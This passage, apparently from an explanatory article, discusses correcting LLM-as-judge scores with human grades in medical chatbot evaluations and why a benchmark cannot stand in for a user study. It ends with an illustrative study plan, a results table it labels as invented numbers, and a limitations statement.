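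The SymptomAI study would have been well suited to this correction because physicians assessed 517 of the 1,228 conversations that Google's grader scored. But those 517 were the earliest conversations, not a random sample, so the correction would be slightly inaccurate if later users differed from earlier ones.

### Why it can't turn a benchmark into a user study

The basic method can't be used to combine a large benchmark with a small clinic study by treating the clinic's patients as the human-graded sample, because it assumes that both sets come from the same population. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses in AI evaluation rely on this kind of fixed, independent sampling.

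Suppose the automatic grader accepts 78% of a model's answers on the benchmark. In the clinic, the grader accepts 60% of the model's answers and doctors accept 58%, so its bias there is two points. The formula gives 78 − 2 = 76%, although the model was right for only 58% of the clinic's patients. The correction removes the grader's bias but doesn't account for the benchmark cases being easier than the clinic's.

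Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that confidence intervals from the standard methods often miss the true value when the rated answers or the raters differ from those in real use. Their method combines a model that predicts human ratings with one that gives more weight to items that resemble those in real use. The result is valid if either model is good enough. The method still assumes that the same kind of person would give the same kind of answer the same rating in both settings.

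Reweighting could help with the mix of diseases, for example by counting calf strains more heavily than clots, but not with behaviour that the benchmark doesn't contain. If every vignette mentions the flight, no set of weights will represent patients who forget to mention it. The benchmark also contains no human decisions for the automatic grades to predict. The two results therefore belong side by side in a paper, as separate measurements.

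### A plan for one paper

Suppose a team wants to report how well a chatbot helps lay people judge symptoms. All the numbers below are invented.

The team registers its outcome measures and analysis in advance and uses one version of the model, with the same instructions and settings throughout. It tests this version on 1,273 public exam questions so readers can compare it with other models. If the company updates the model before the user study ends, the team keeps the old version or repeats everything.

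The main cases are 40 new vignettes, including Anna's. Ten describe emergencies, and several describe people with nothing seriously wrong. Doctors agree on the reference diagnoses and dispositions before anyone tests the model. The model, working alone, then answers each vignette 20 times, each in a fresh session so that earlier cases can't influence it. Its result on a vignette counts as correct if most of the 20 answers are correct.

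For the user study, the team recruits 1,200 lay participants and randomly assigns them to use either the chatbot or their usual sources. Each person reads two of the same 40 vignettes, which gives 30 answers per vignette in each group. Both the participants and the model may name up to three conditions and must choose one level of care, so neither gains from a longer list. An automatic grader checks all 1,200 chats for a correct suggestion. Doctors grade a random 200 of them, and the team uses their grades to correct the automatic grader's average.

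| What the team measured | Correct diagnosis (95% interval) | Correct disposition (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, public exam questions | 88% (86% to 90%) | Not tested |
| Model alone, 40 vignettes | 90% (77% to 96%) | 65% (50% to 78%) |
| Model's suggestions during the chats | 70% (62% to 78%) | 58% (50% to 66%) |
| People with the chatbot | 46% (38% to 54%) | 50% (42% to 58%) |
| People with their usual sources | 44% (36% to 52%) | 47% (39% to 55%) |
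| Difference between the two groups of people | 2 points (−3 to 7) | 3 points (−2 to 8) |

The exam score has by far the narrowest interval of any accuracy in the table, but it is the weakest evidence of whether the chatbot helps. The intervals in the other rows account for clustering by case, so the model's interval is still wide after 800 runs. The difference between the two groups of people is more precise than either group's score, because both groups had the same vignettes and a hard vignette lowers both scores.

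Diagnostic accuracy is 90% standalone and 46% assisted, and the row between them shows where the loss occurred. Accuracy fell by about 20 points during the conversation and 24 when people chose their final answers, although this split depends on the order of the steps, as it did for Raman and colleagues. The developer could improve both the chatbot's questions and the way it presents its suggestions. The last row matters most to a hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot. On these cases, the chatbot probably adds no more than about seven points to the accuracy people reach without it.

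The paper also needs a BenchmarkCard for the vignettes and a plain statement of what neither part tested. For this study, it might read:

> No participant was ill, and nobody had to act on a decision. Neither part measured whether the chatbot changes how soon patients see a doctor or what happens to them. All participants could read and type comfortably in English. Ten emergency vignettes are too few to show how often the chatbot misses emergencies, because a chatbot that misses about a quarter of emergencies could still get all ten right. The results apply only to this version of the model.
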